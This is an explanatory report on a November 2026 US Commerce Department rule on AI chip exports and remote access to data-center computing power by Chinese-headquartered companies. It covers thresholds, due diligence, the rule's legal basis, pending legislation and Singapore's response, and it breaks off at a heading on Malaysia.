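The rule also affects companies that design their own chips but have others make them. A foundry, such as TSMC, manufactures chips to other companies' designs. A packaging plant then mounts the finished silicon, often together with memory, in a package that can be installed in a computer. The foundry and the packaging plant may not know what the chip is for.

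The problem became public in 2024, when TSMC silicon was found in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese technology group that TSMC was not allowed to supply. TSMC had made matching silicon for another Chinese design company, Sophgo, and stopped supplying it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule that reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip (one that calculates rather than stores data) with an advanced process, roughly the 16-nanometer generation or newer, it has to presume that the chip is an AI chip for data centers, in the strictest category, 3A090.a.

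Under the 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging plant could overcome that presumption in several ways. The simplest was for the chip's designer to have "approved" or "authorized" status, since BIS then accepted the designer's own statement about the chip. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company could certify that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. That limit separates AI chips from phone processors fairly well, since an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a good phone processor has around 20 billion. The rule allowed somewhat higher counts in later years for chips without the fast memory that AI processors need.

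The November 2026 rule keeps the presumption but closes some of these routes to designers without approved or authorized status. Morrison Foerster explains that the routes a designer loses depend on where it is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The affected designers are those from places for which AI chips need a license, which now include the five countries.

Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a 20-billion-transistor chip for network equipment, and TSMC makes it. In October 2026, TSMC could have relied on a certified transistor count to ship the chips to Singapore without a license. If Singaporean designers can no longer use that route, the start-up has to seek approved status from BIS, or TSMC has to get a license, even though nobody would use the chip to train an AI model. Either could delay a small company by months.

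Dent says the purpose is to stop Chinese designers from having advanced chips made in factories outside China. BIS says more generally that it wants oversight of companies from "certain countries" that use advanced factories in others. The two descriptions are consistent if BIS is worried about front companies. A Chinese designer that openly placed an order with TSMC would already have faced the controls, but one that set up a design house in Kuala Lumpur with hard-to-trace owners might have avoided them by keeping each piece of silicon under the transistor limit. Closing that route also burdens every genuine designer in the same countries, and Malaysia and Singapore have both spent public money to attract such companies.

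### What remains of the AI Diffusion Rule

Packaging plants in the five countries also depend on the manufacturing exception (formally License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing), one of the few surviving parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. A Taiwanese-owned plant in Penang does not qualify for the exclusion for American companies, so its customers have to rely on this exception. The exception had little practical use while the AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced, but much ordinary factory work in Malaysia now depends on it to continue without a US license.

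The other important provision to survive is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule. Chips shipped from Taiwan to a newly named country would already be under US law, so the Secretary's power to add countries is effective at once.

Most of the rest has gone:

| Part of the AI Diffusion Rule | Status since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| License requirement for advanced chips to every country | Removed; the 2023 country groups apply again, plus the five countries |
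| Quotas for each middle-tier country | Removed |
| Exceptions for companies from allied countries and for small orders | Removed |
| Control on the weights of the largest unpublished models (4E091) | Removed |
| Exception for chip manufacturing | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing | Kept |

The quotas had come with special approvals for trusted data center operators. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 rule, describes two kinds. American and some allied companies could apply for a "universal" approval to build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, while companies from most other countries could apply for a "national" approval for specified locations. A Malaysian operator could in principle have obtained a national approval and received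 chips for years without separate licenses. The November 2026 rule gives American companies much of what the universal approval offered and requires them to prove less beforehand. Operators from the five countries have to rely on individual licenses.

Now that 4E091 has ended, a company no longer has to check whether sending a trained model abroad requires a license under that heading. A Chinese developer that lawfully trains a model of any size in Johor can copy the weights to Beijing. BIS has gone back to controlling the chips, for which it can at least refuse a license before any training starts.

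## When does renting computing power to a Chinese company need a license?

The remote-access control lets data centers abroad rent chips to Chinese companies up to a limit. Once a data center supplies such companies with more than 12 million TPP, roughly the computing power of 758 H100s, advanced chips for that data center need a US license. The control is in section 744.24 of the EAR, and it applies when all of these conditions hold:

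- Somebody exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip, or a server that contains one, to or within any foreign country.
- Whoever does so has "knowledge" at the time that the item is for a data center with the customers described below.
- The data center will provide those customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power.
- The customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent has its headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau.

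Most of the customers that matter in practice are Chinese, but a Russian or Iranian company counts in the same way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", because a Chinese company already needed a license to receive the chips themselves. BIS wants to keep such companies from renting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. It fears these models could help China's military and intelligence services develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation.

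Renting chips is still less restricted than owning them. A Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary needs a license to receive a single H100, but it can rent 757 of them from a Japanese operator without anyone needing a license.

### Which chips and which data centers

The control covers nearly the same items as the five-country license requirement, including related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes one omission, high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor) that a company ships separately.

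The control also applies in places where advanced chips otherwise need no license. If a Japanese cloud company orders servers for its site in Osaka and plans to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Beijing developer, its supplier needs a license. The supplier would not need one if the customers were all Japanese. Similarly, an American cloud company in Johor can receive H100s without a license under the five-country requirement, but not if it will rent 800 of them to ByteDance.

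The control does not cover a data center in Virginia, because nobody exports, reexports or transfers chips abroad to supply it. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same 800 H100s there without triggering section 744.24.

Read literally, the license requirement covers all advanced chips sent to the data center, including those for other customers, because BIS applies it to items "destined for use in data centers" that provide significant computing power to the listed companies. Suppose an operator in Osaka already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company under a license, then orders 5,000 more for a Japanese carmaker at the same site. The supplier would need a license for those 5,000 too, because they are going to a data center that already provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. A small contract with a Chinese customer could therefore delay every later delivery of advanced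 chips to the site.

Mixing the chips with foreign parts does not take them outside the control. Normally, a foreign-made product is not subject to the EAR for most destinations if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. A factory in Thailand could in principle use this allowance for a prefabricated data center containing $20 million of chips and $80 million of generators, cooling equipment and steel. Morrison Foerster explains that companies may not rely on the allowance if they know, at any point in the supply chain, that the chips are for a use the control covers.

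### What a supplier has to know

Suppliers rarely know for certain whom a data center will serve in two years, but "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer such awareness if a company deliberately ignored the facts or avoided learning them, for example by not asking about a buyer's customers because it suspected the answer.

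Whether a supplier broke the rule depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If a server manufacturer asked sensible questions, received plausible answers and shipped the servers, it did not break the rule just because the buyer signed a contract with Alibaba a year later. The buyer is then responsible for the license requirement.

The rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This covers more than the test for a license does. For example, a Singapore company in which a Chinese investor holds 30% does not count as Chinese under that test if its headquarters are in Singapore and it has no parent company elsewhere. The operator must still find out about the 30% stake, because the investor may hold a larger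 stake than is visible.

A careful operator would identify each large customer's ultimate owners, ask who will use the computing power, and look for warning signs, such as a two-month-old company with three employees paying in advance for 2,000 chips. Chip suppliers need much of the same information before they ship, so they will probably start adding questions about customers to their contracts with data centers.

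### Direct and indirect customers

The control covers computing power that a data center provides "directly or indirectly". A direct customer has its own contract with the operator. Access would be indirect if, for example, a Malaysian operator rented 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean reseller, which then rented them to a Chinese developer in Hangzhou.

BIS also covers computing power provided "to or for" a company. The word "for" seems to include work that somebody else does on a Chinese company's behalf. For example, a software firm in Bangkok could rent the chips in its own name, train a model to a Chinese client's specifications and hand over the result without the client ever logging in to the data center.

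The rule is harder to apply to a Thai firm that trains a model for its own purposes and later sells it to a Chinese company, or to a service that lets anyone send questions to a model over the internet. Millions of people in China could use a model that runs on chips in Singapore. If the model's developer is a Singaporean company without a Chinese parent, the natural reading is that the data center supplies computing power to the developer, and the users receive only answers. That reading would be harder to defend if a Chinese company bought a very large volume of answers.

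Under section 744.24, a subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese wherever it is registered. For example, the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in 2025 worked through a subsidiary registered first in Singapore and then in Malaysia. It would count as Chinese under either registration.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

An operator can find how many chips exceed the threshold by dividing 12 million by the TPP of one chip (its speed times the bit length). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold, with a total of 12,000,656. The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same processing speed.

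TMTPost's *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s, which is close enough for most purposes. Chips of the newer Blackwell generation reach it much sooner:

| Nvidia chip | Fastest format for TPP | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion operations at 16 bits | 4,992 | 2,404 |
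| H100 and H200 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 9,000 trillion at 4 bits | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200, per processor | 10,000 trillion at 4 bits | 40,000 | 301 |
| GB300, per processor | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 |

With 72 processors in each GB300 rack, two racks stay below the threshold (8.64 million TPP) and three exceed it (12.96 million). At the price of about $3.2 million that Megaspeed recorded for each, a customer would reach the limit with roughly $10 million of equipment. The 249 racks that seem to match Alibaba's agreement with Megaspeed come to about 1.08 billion TPP, or 90 times the threshold. (Their 16-bit speed alone gives the lower figure of 60 times.)

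The GB300's high TPP comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers, which are most useful for running a finished model. Developers still do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit, where the GB300 is no faster than the GB200. In 16-bit work, 201 GB300s are about a third slower than 758 H100s. A customer who rents the newest chips therefore reaches the limit with less training power than one who rents older chips.

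TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, not its total use over time. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s for one week exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it despite getting about 18 times as much computing done.

Reserved chips also seem to count even while they are idle, because BIS refers to "access to" a significant volume of computing power. When a customer pays by the hour and rents a different number of chips each day, the operator would need to know whether BIS counts the peak or the average, and the cautious choice is to use the peak.

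### What a company can do below the threshold

A cluster at the 12 million TPP threshold is far too small to train a leading 2026 model in a reasonable time. According to TMTPost, frontier models commonly require tens of thousands of chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s has 317 million TPP, 26 times the limit.

Total computation is a better comparison than the number of chips. At 16 bits, 757 H100s can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Training runs usually achieve less than half of the rated speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40%, the cluster would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The 757 chips would need more than 50 years to do that much. The leading developers do not publish figures for their 2026 models,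 but those models probably took at least as much computing.

Chinese developers have trained strong models with much less computing power. DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower connections, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. That cluster had 32.4 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. On 757 H800s, few enough to stay under the threshold, the same training would have taken about five months instead of two. A company willing to wait that long could still rent enough chips at one site, without a license, to train a model that was among the world's best open models at the end of 2024, but it would have little computing power left for the experiments that precede such a run.

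The control covers running models as well as training them, and a popular service can need more chips than a training run did. On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek's public service used an average of about 1,800 H800s, according to the company's figures. Those chips total 28.7 million TPP, which would be well above today's limit if DeepSeek had rented them all in one foreign data center. TMTPost points out that smaller training jobs and services can continue below the limit.

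The threshold is also less than half the yearly allowance for small orders under the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, although Chinese companies did not qualify for that allowance.

### When two data centers count as one

BIS counts "linked data centers" as one when it applies the 12 million TPP threshold, so an operator can't stay below it by spreading a customer's chips over several linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities on a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links are enough, so the buildings can be far apart.

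Suppose an operator has two sites in Johor and rents 400 H100s at each to Chinese companies:

| Site | H100s for Chinese customers | TPP | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site, not linked | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| Second site, not linked | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| Both sites, if linked | 800 | 12,665,600 | Yes |

(The last column concerns only the remote-access control. New chips for a Malaysian-owned site need a license anyway.)

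The provision makes technical sense because developers can train one model at several sites if the connections between them are fast. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centers. Sites that cannot work together are less useful for training, though a Chinese company could still use them for separate experiments or to answer users' questions.

Large cloud companies will find it difficult to tell where a linked group ends. They normally build several data centers in one metropolitan area and run them as a unit, so that customers notice nothing if one fails. Those data centers would count as one group. But they also copy data between continents and let customers move work from Singapore to Frankfurt. If this were enough to link data centers, all of a company's data centers worldwide could form a single group with a single limit of 12 million TPP.

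A customer could also create the link. A Chinese developer might rent 400 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and use its own software to train one model on all 800. Each operator might have no way to learn of the other's 400. The "knowledge" requirement would probably protect both operators, in which case nobody would have to apply for a license.

Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS could count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If the Chinese customers use one data center with no working connection to the others, the operator has a good argument that serving them does not create a license requirement for chips going to the other sites. Separation does not reduce the computing power the Chinese customers receive.

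### One customer or all of them together

In the rule's opening pages, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" headquartered in the listed countries, and in others to "companies" there. The law firms that summarized the rule also differ. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, refers to more than 12 million TPP going to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster and Stan use "companies".

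Many ordinary cases depend on whether BIS adds customers together or counts each one separately. If a data center in Osaka has three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each, each customer receives 4.7 million TPP and the three together receive 14.2 million. The operator's next delivery needs a license only if BIS adds them together.

If BIS counted each customer separately, twenty Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s in the same building, 14,000 chips in all, without a license. Companies in the same group could also split an order among themselves, unless BIS counted all companies with the same ultimate parent as one customer.

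Adding all customers together closes that gap but also catches very different business. A cloud company with 800 small Chinese customers, each renting one H100 to test software, would exceed the threshold although none of them could train a large model. BIS says it aims to limit access to computing power "at a computing power level" sufficient for advanced models. For small customers like these, counting each customer separately fits that aim better. The phrase "aggregate TPP" may refer to adding up chips, customers or both, so it does not settle which count applies.

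Until BIS clarifies this, an operator runs less risk if it counts all its Chinese customers together. Doing so mainly hurts small Chinese customers, because the operator may prefer to turn them away when its total approaches the limit.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which pick products or videos for users. BIS says these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses.

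The exemption is important to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, and to Alibaba and other companies with online shops in Southeast Asia. They can keep renting large numbers of advanced chips for recommendations, with no limit on the total. TMTPost stresses that the exemption does not cover training or running generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

The BIS exemption depends on what the chips are used for rather than which company uses them, so someone has to know what they are running. This is difficult for cloud companies, which often promise not to look at their customers' work and may have no technical way to do so. The same H100 can rank videos during the evening peak and train a language model overnight. Companies also increasingly build recommender systems with the same methods as language models. An operator could ask the customer for a written assurance,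 measure how the chips behave, or keep a separate cluster for recommendations. If the customer lied, only the separate cluster would give the operator much protection, and only if the operator controlled what ran on it.

BIS's summary of the exemption does not say how to treat a customer with both exempt and non-exempt uses. Suppose ByteDance rents 1,000 H100s in one data center, using 600 for recommendations and 400 for a chatbot. If the 600 recommendation chips do not count, ByteDance has 6.3 million TPP and needs no license. If they do count, it has 15.8 million, and at least the chatbot's share would seem to need one. The first reading fits BIS's reason for the exemption better, because computing power that poses no threat by itself does not make the chatbot more dangerous. But it would also give customers a reason to label as much of their work "recommendation" as they can.

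### When a data center changes its customers

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator, or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. Under the EAR, this change of use counts as an in-country transfer, even though the chips haven't moved.

For example, if an operator in Osaka bought 3,000 H100s in 2025 for a Japanese bank and the bank leaves in 2027, the operator needs a license before renting 1,000 of the chips to a Shanghai company. The original supplier is not involved. Morrison Foerster explains that the duty applies to the company that now has the chips, even if it took no part in the original sale, so it would also bind a firm that had since bought the data center.

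A rental that starts below the limit can come to need a license as it grows. An operator can rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a license, but adding 58 more would exceed the limit. A change in a customer's ownership may also create the need for a license. If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean developer that rents 2,000 H100s, the developer acquires a Chinese ultimate parent, even though its contract and chips stay the same. Given the rule's purpose, the operator should then need a license, but it may first learn of the purchase from the news. A contract that requires customers to announce such changes in advance would help.

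### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

Many data centers were above the threshold when the rule took effect. BIS has given them until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

Johnson reports that companies with pending chip sales have the same 90 days, but BIS gives this time only to data centers, and only for services they were already providing. New chips for such a data center need a license immediately. Computing power that a Chinese company had reserved but not begun to use before the rule probably needs one immediately too. That would affect some of the companies that Reuters says were hurrying to secure capacity in the second week of November.

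An operator must obtain the license by February 17, and applying by then does not meet the requirement as worded. The government's review may take 90 days or more, so an operator that spent December studying its customers' ownership could apply in good faith and still have no answer in time. It would then have to suspend part of the service, reduce it to 12 million TPP, or continue without a license and hope that BIS is lenient.

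BIS does not specify the "future export restrictions", but they could include refusing licenses for the operator's next chips or adding the operator to the Entity List. The threat matters more to an operator that is still expanding. If it is in Malaysia, it now needs a US license for every delivery, so BIS could stop its growth by refusing licenses. An operator that already has all the chips it wants might risk the restrictions until it needs spare parts, though being put on the Entity List would also cut it off from other American goods.

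The wording is weaker for existing services than for new transactions, where shipping without a required license is clearly a violation. For existing services, BIS describes a consequence for later exports but does not say outright that continuing the service is illegal, perhaps because it doubts its power over chips already in place. Morrison Foerster also says that how the duty to apply interacts with the recommender exemption needs examination. The sensible reading is that a data center whose Chinese customers only run recommender systems need not apply, since BIS does not consider those systems a threat.

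### How BIS will decide

BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, so a Chinese customer is not by itself a reason for refusal. BIS could approve a modest cluster for a carmaker's design office but refuse one of the same size for a laboratory with military contracts. It could also attach conditions, such as a limit on TPP, a ban on passing the computing power to others, or regular reports on who uses it.

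Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, considers one future in which President Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies, and another in which Washington enforces strict limits. BIS could pursue either policy through its licensing decisions, without amending section 744.24. An operator deciding now whether to keep a Chinese customer knows the threshold above which it needs a license, but has little idea how likely it is to get one.

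### What companies can ask BIS to change

Anyone may comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. Companies file through the government's regulations website under the number BIS-2026-0628. They can keep trade secrets, such as details about their customers, out of the public record if they mark them as confidential, explain why and supply a public version.

Morrison Foerster says the 12 million threshold and how BIS adds up computing power are key issues for these comments. It suggests that companies raise their concerns directly or through trade associations, which can speak for firms that would rather not draw attention to their Chinese business.

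Operators could ask BIS to say whether it counts customers separately, to define linked data centers so that ordinary backups between regions do not count as a link, and to explain how it counts chips with mixed uses. They could also ask for a threshold that rises as chips improve, because the current one is fixed and customers can rent fewer chips of each new generation before reaching it. Those who favor tighter controls can also ask BIS for a lower threshold or a limit on total use over a year.

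BIS has no deadline for answering the comments. The comment period ends only 29 days before the February 17 deadline, so operators with existing Chinese customers will probably face that deadline under the current text. In the meantime, BIS can publish answers to common questions, as it has done for earlier chip rules, and that would be enough to settle how to count customers.

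## Does the Commerce Department have the legal power to control remote access?

The Commerce Department clearly has the power to control chip shipments, but whether it can control chip rentals is uncertain. The remote-access control mostly avoids this question by requiring a license to send chips to a data center or to put chips already there to a new use. The control is probably lawful for new shipments. The legal case is weaker for chips that data centers already had when the rule took effect, and weakest for those already serving Chinese companies.

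### What the law covers

BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill (Bloomberg Government, *BGOV Bill Analysis*, 2026). The Act covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of "items" (goods, software and technology) and gives BIS no general power over services such as cloud computing. BIS can restrict Americans from helping foreign weapons programs or military intelligence services, but this exception does not extend to ordinary commercial rentals of computing power.

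BIS based its 2009 advisory opinion on the same distinction, reasoning that a company renting out computing capacity doesn't send the customer any item. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. BIS also said in several opinions that letting foreigners use software on an American server wasn't an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

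The two opinions predate the 2018 Act, so a court would not have to read them as interpretations of it. But they were public when Congress wrote the Act, and Congress did not extend the controls to computing services. Opponents of the rule could argue that Congress accepted BIS's position.

### How the rule works around the problem

Renting out chips is a service, but shipping them to the data center is an export or reexport of an item, and the rule applies the license requirement to that shipment. For chips whose use changes later, BIS relies on the Act's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use within the same country.

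BIS can therefore require a license without calling the rental an export. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" what BIS's earlier position allows but does not entirely overturn that position.

The main argument for the rule is that the Act requires BIS to identify end uses that threaten national security and to restrict shipments for them. BIS has controlled end uses for decades. For example, an exporter needs a license to sell even an ordinary pump if it knows the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons. In October 2022, BIS applied the same method to computing by requiring a license for many items if the exporter knew they were for a supercomputer in China. The new control adds another end use to the list, and the Act does not clearly require the company BIS is worried about to take possession of the item.

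The main argument against the department having this power is that the end use hardly differs from one customer to the next. Using a pump to make nerve gas is different from using it to make fertilizer, but a data center can run the same training job for a Japanese company without a license and needs a license to run it for a Chinese company. A court could conclude that BIS is regulating the computing service rather than the chips. BIS could answer that the Act also lets it restrict shipments because of the foreign companies involved, and that who benefits from the computing power matters as much to national security as what the job is.

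When the press reported in August 2026 that officials were drafting a remote-access rule, export-control lawyers said that BIS would need new legislation, according to Tom's Hardware. Many members of Congress seem to have thought so too. In a January House debate (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026), Representative Mike Lawler said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access" under existing laws and regulations. Representative Michael Baumgartner said that the bill under debate would let the Commerce Department require a license when, for example, a Chinese firm rents a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center. The November 2026 rule now imposes that requirement for large clusters without the bill.

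These statements are weaker evidence than they seem. Courts give little weight to what members of Congress say about a law that an earlier Congress passed. The members were also mostly describing a gap in the existing controls, and BIS can have a power that it has not yet used. Representative Gabe Amo said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, and pointed out that the AI Diffusion Rule had included measures against it. BIS issued that rule under the same Act but never enforced it, so no court had to decide whether those measures were lawful.

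### Chips that are already in place

BIS's case is weaker for chips that a data center received before it had Chinese customers. BIS treats the change of customer as a new end use, but the operator could reply that it is still renting out the chips, as it did before. The operator could also argue that the end user hasn't changed, since BIS has generally treated the operator, not its customers, as the recipient of the hardware. BIS would probably respond that it can define end uses more precisely than "renting", just as it distinguishes between civilian and military uses of the same machine, and either side could win.

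If a Chinese company was already renting the chips on November 19 and continues to rent them, it is hard to identify any transfer. But BIS has threatened to restrict future exports, and its ordinary licensing powers allow it to do so. It can therefore pressure an operator to end a service that BIS may have no power to prohibit.

### Were the earlier data centers legal?

Morrison Foerster writes that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that gave remote access to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. These assertions could be expensive for operators and their suppliers. BIS can't punish a company for breaking a rule that did not exist yet, but it can say that the older rules already required a license. The usual time limit for penalties is five years, so even shipments from October 2022, when the chip controls began,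 still fall within it.

Such a claim could rest on the wording of the older license requirement. In the rule's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes that requirement as covering advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" D:5 countries or Macau. Companies have generally understood this to mean chips that such an entity receives. If "for" also includes chips that a Malaysian operator buys to fill a Chinese customer's order, some past shipments needed a license even though the customer never owned the hardware. Megaspeed's purchases, some of which seem to match Alibaba's orders, would be an obvious test case.

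Operators have good answers to this. They can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and Wiley states that US export controls did not bar data centers from providing this kind of access before the new rule. American courts generally require an agency to give fair warning of what is illegal before it punishes anyone. BIS also gave existing data centers 90 days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their business was already illegal. A company that bought chips as a front for a Chinese owner would have a much weaker defense, because its problem would be who owned the chips, not the rental.

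### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove most of the doubt about future rentals by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*. The House version would add "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, regardless of when the chips arrived.

The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers access through negligence as well as deliberate access, but does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases. Bloomberg Government describes the bill as prohibiting such access without a license, but BIS would still have to write the rules specifying who needs one. BIS would have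 to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

The Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower. Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton introduced it in December 2025 with Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. It would require the Commerce Secretary to find that a use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, and it gives examples such as training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction.

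| | November 2026 rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What BIS can license | Shipping chips, or changing their use | Remote access | Providing remote access through cloud infrastructure |
| Whose access matters | Companies based in D:5 countries or Macau | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Chips inside the United States | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the customer connects from abroad |
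| End date | None | None | 10 years after enactment |

The House passed its version of the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on the legislation-tracking site The Lobby. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate has not passed it. The House also passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not.

A different group of export-control bills is moving faster. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach three of them to the annual defense bill. The main one is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other two are probably the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which were under discussion when *Beijing denounces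 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described plans to add three such measures to the defense bill. If so, the Remote Access Security Act has been left out, although the final text was not yet public when Scott agreed.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. The act would help BIS find Chinese customers but would not settle whether BIS can require a license to serve them.

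### Could a court strike down the rule?

Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed regulation, consider public comments and then usually wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from these steps, so it could put the rule into force three days after releasing it. BIS often invites comments anyway, and did so for its January 2025 rule on chip factories, which was also an interim final rule.

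The same section of the Act exempts BIS's export controls from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies normally use that law to challenge a regulation on the grounds that the agency exceeded its powers, ignored evidence or failed to explain itself. Neither version of the Remote Access Security Act would change the exemption.

A company can still argue that BIS acted entirely outside its legal powers, but courts rarely accept that argument. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that such a claim generally requires the agency to have violated a specific prohibition in the law. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, argued that the Act did not allow listings for human rights reasons. A federal appeals court refused in 2022 to suspend the listing. By contrast, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi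 quickly won a court order against a Pentagon blacklist in 2021, because the usual kind of court review was available in that case.

The Act does not specifically prohibit BIS from considering a data center's customers, so a direct challenge to the remote-access control would probably fail. Constitutional claims would not help a Malaysian or Japanese operator much either, since foreign companies operating abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution.

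A company would have a better chance if BIS tried to fine it or the Justice Department prosecuted it. The government would then have to show that an export or transfer took place, and the company could argue that none did. An operator that simply kept serving an existing Chinese customer would have the strongest defense. BIS can avoid having to prove an export or transfer by refusing the operator new chips instead of punishing it.

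Press reports and law firms' alerts from the rule's first weeks do not mention a lawsuit, though a company may have filed one unnoticed. Chip suppliers and growing data centers have a practical reason not to sue, because they will need licenses from BIS.

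## How have the affected governments and companies responded?

Singapore and Malaysia have promised to cooperate with the United States, while asking for easier access to chips and clearer rules. Thailand's investment agency expects little harm. Data center operators and their lenders have been more worried. Malaysian bankers said about half the financing deals for new projects had stalled even before the rule came out, and data center shares fell sharply the day after. American cloud companies can still bring in chips without a license and may win customers from local operators.

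### Singapore

Hours after BIS released the rule, two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying it, talking to affected companies, and exploring with US authorities how to "facilitate trusted access" for Singapore companies (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The ministries did not define "trusted access", which could mean a standing approval for companies that pass certain checks, similar to the "national" approvals that disappeared with the AI Diffusion Rule.

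On November 17, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US undersecretary of commerce who oversees BIS and is the most important official for licenses. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for continued access, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Suppliers still need a license for shipments to Singaporean companies.

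Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but that it can help American officials inspect companies there and will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around the controls. This help is useful to BIS because its agents have no power to search a data center in Singapore on their own. They inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 with the Singaporean government's help.

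Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist Singapore's own investigations in return, despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Supermicro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). After the meeting between Teo and Kessler, however, the digital ministry praised the "strong track record" of cooperation between the two countries' agencies.

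Wong expects some effect on Singapore's trade but thinks the country can manage it. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1% of its chips were in use there. Most of the chips behind that revenue never enter the country. The five-country license requirement depends on where chips are shipped, not where they are billed, so servers that a company in Singapore buys for delivery to Japan do not need a license under it. Wong said his government was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centers use in Singapore.

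Some of the best-known AI developers in Singapore are American. Teo mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have all set up activities there. Their suppliers can use the exclusion for companies with an American headquarters or parent, so the rule should do little to discourage them from expanding. A Singaporean start-up that wants its own cluster, however, has to wait for a license.

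### Malaysia

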